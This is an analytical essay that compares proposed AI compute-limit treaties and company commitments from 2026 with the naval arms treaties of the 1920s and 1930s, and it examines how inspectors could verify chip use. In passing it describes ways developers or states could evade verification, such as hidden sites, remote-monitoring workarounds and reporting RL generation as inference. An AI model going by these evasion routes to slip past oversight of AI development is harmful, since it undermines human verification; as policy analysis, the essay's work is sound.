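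Finke bases the four-month estimate on construction times. The fastest builders finished a data centre for frontier AI in about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows twelve. Finke is considering a country outside the agreement that has just bought the chips and started building, so the members need time to stay ahead of it. The London treaty of 1930 addressed a similar danger with the clause that let Britain exceed its limits if France built too much. But the estimate is of little use for a member that already has 250,000 chips doing something else, because that member has nothing to build.

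This may be why the November draft relies on permission. In 1927 a state would only have had to tell the others its plans. Under the draft, the developer of any run above 10^22 FLOP must hand over its code and data for review, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors can block the run in advance.

### Small states and single models

One pool would suit a state with few chips for the same reason it suited France. A state with 50,000 chips would need 281 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP if it could use only a sixth of them for training, but 47 days if it could use them all. Small navies had the same difficulty in 1930, so the League's draft convention gave them more freedom to transfer tonnage between ship types.

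Whether to exempt small states from a cap on AI computing depends on which danger the agreement is meant to prevent. Exempting small navies was safe because they could add only a few submarines. That reasoning fails for AI if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once, because one large training run would then matter just as much in a small country as in a large one. It holds up better if governments worry more about the military balance, since a small state with one strong model and few chips to run it on can do less with it.

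### What the companies offered in November 2026

Companies have started to limit themselves while governments have no agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller-scale research continued. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as intended). No security incident had prompted the decision.

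The delay restricted one use of computing without limiting the total. Chips that would have pretrained the new model could run experiments or serve customers instead. In naval terms, Anthropic cut one category and allowed unlimited transfer to the others. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. So small an effect from a six-week delay is consistent with most of the work continuing in other ways, though other assumptions in the forecast may explain part of the difference. Lifland would rather pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown, and names the November 2025 draft as one possible deal. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

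Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This is a purer limit by use, because Anthropic may use the model for anything else during those two weeks. Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the 14 days were so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

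Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting results instead of computing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that developers track perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Lower is better, and developers usually quote its logarithm, the loss. Pachocki wants companies to share limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

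The proposal addresses a weakness of compute caps, which is that developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that, for this reason, perplexity is a much better guide than compute alone. But the companies do not yet measure perplexity in a common unit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Each company also tests its models on its own private code. Navies had the same problem before 1922, because every country weighed its ships differently.

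### Progress outside the limit

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists his figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is an index of general capability that Anthropic calculates.

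| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan warns that companies facing such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". Japan's shipyards made a similar shift after the London treaty restricted 8-inch guns, fitting fifteen smaller guns to a light cruiser. A limit on pretraining compute alone would have the same defect as a limit on loss. The November draft avoids the most serious part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning as training.

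A more serious problem is that, according to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to the recent growth in capabilities, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more. Kaplan thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting it would still slow developers down.

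Even 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the ceiling in the treaty drafts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP while staying under the 10^24 ceiling in a little over four years, and sooner if progress has sped up. Warship designers also improved their ships between 1922 and 1936, but an equal gain would have meant fitting the fighting strength of a 35,000-ton battleship into 350 tons in the same four years. Tonnage stayed about as crude a measure as it had been in 1922, whereas a fixed compute ceiling permits more capable models every year. That is why the thresholds in Miotti's draft are expected to be lowered over time and the November draft restricts research into better algorithms.

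### Telling one use from another

Naval attachés could tell a submarine from a destroyer by sight, though they could not tell that a Japanese cruiser was 3,000 tons over the limit. A chip looks the same whatever it is computing, so limits by use need a kind of inspection that the naval treaties did not include.

Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors might check what chips are used for. Owners would move every group of chips above the 16-chip limit to a declared site, where inspectors could use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were computing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check that the results matched. The most useful physical clue is the traffic between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were computing,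 the owner would have to switch them off.

These are engineering judgements, not trial results. Scher and colleagues say research on verification is at an early stage, and they think chip owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring. They cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips with built-in controls that could resist a determined state, and they had seen no significant progress since. Until such chips exist, they expect that inspectors will have to be on site all the time.

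They are more confident about detecting the training of a new model than about checking what an existing model is used for. In August 2025 this seemed tolerable to them, because existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research very far. That assumption has weakened. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that increasingly help to build their successors. When a model writes code for a customer and then for its developer's next training run, the chips do the same kind of work, and no measurement of power or network traffic would show the difference in purpose.

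Someone with access to the company's records might see the difference. Anthropic proposes to publish how it allocates its compute and to let outside evaluators working inside the company check the figures. This resembles the declared division of tonnage that France offered in 1927, but without a total or a limit on changes. A company may accept such evaluators from an independent organisation in its own country, but a government would find it much harder to accept a rival's officials in that role.

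Reinforcement learning makes even the line between training and inference uncertain, because the model has to be run many times to produce the attempts that the training process learns from. The share of computing spent on running the model varies. In an invented example, a developer spends 4 × 10^23 FLOP on generating attempts and 10^23 on updating the model. The total is five times the post-training limit in the November draft if all of it counts as training, but the run is exactly at the limit if only the updates count. The draft's definition of training seems broad enough to include both parts, but a developer could generate the attempts at another site, report the work as inference and train on the saved results later.

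A single total would avoid most of these disputes, because inspectors would only have to count chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Thirty hidden sites of 900 chips each would add 27,000 to the invented state's 300,000, or 9 per cent, about as much as the transfer allowed between cruisers and destroyers in 1930. The naval powers could check either kind of limit with much the same information, so they could argue about which they preferred. For computing, the limit that gives more protection against a sudden large training run is also harder to verify.

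Slower connections between chips might reduce that difficulty. The November draft would let inspectors restrict these connections so that a data centre can run models but not train them. Its owner would then have to install new equipment before using it for training, which takes longer than loading software and is easier to see. This would make the data centre a little more like a ship, whose type is fixed when it is built. The data centre could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning, because generating them does not require fast connections.
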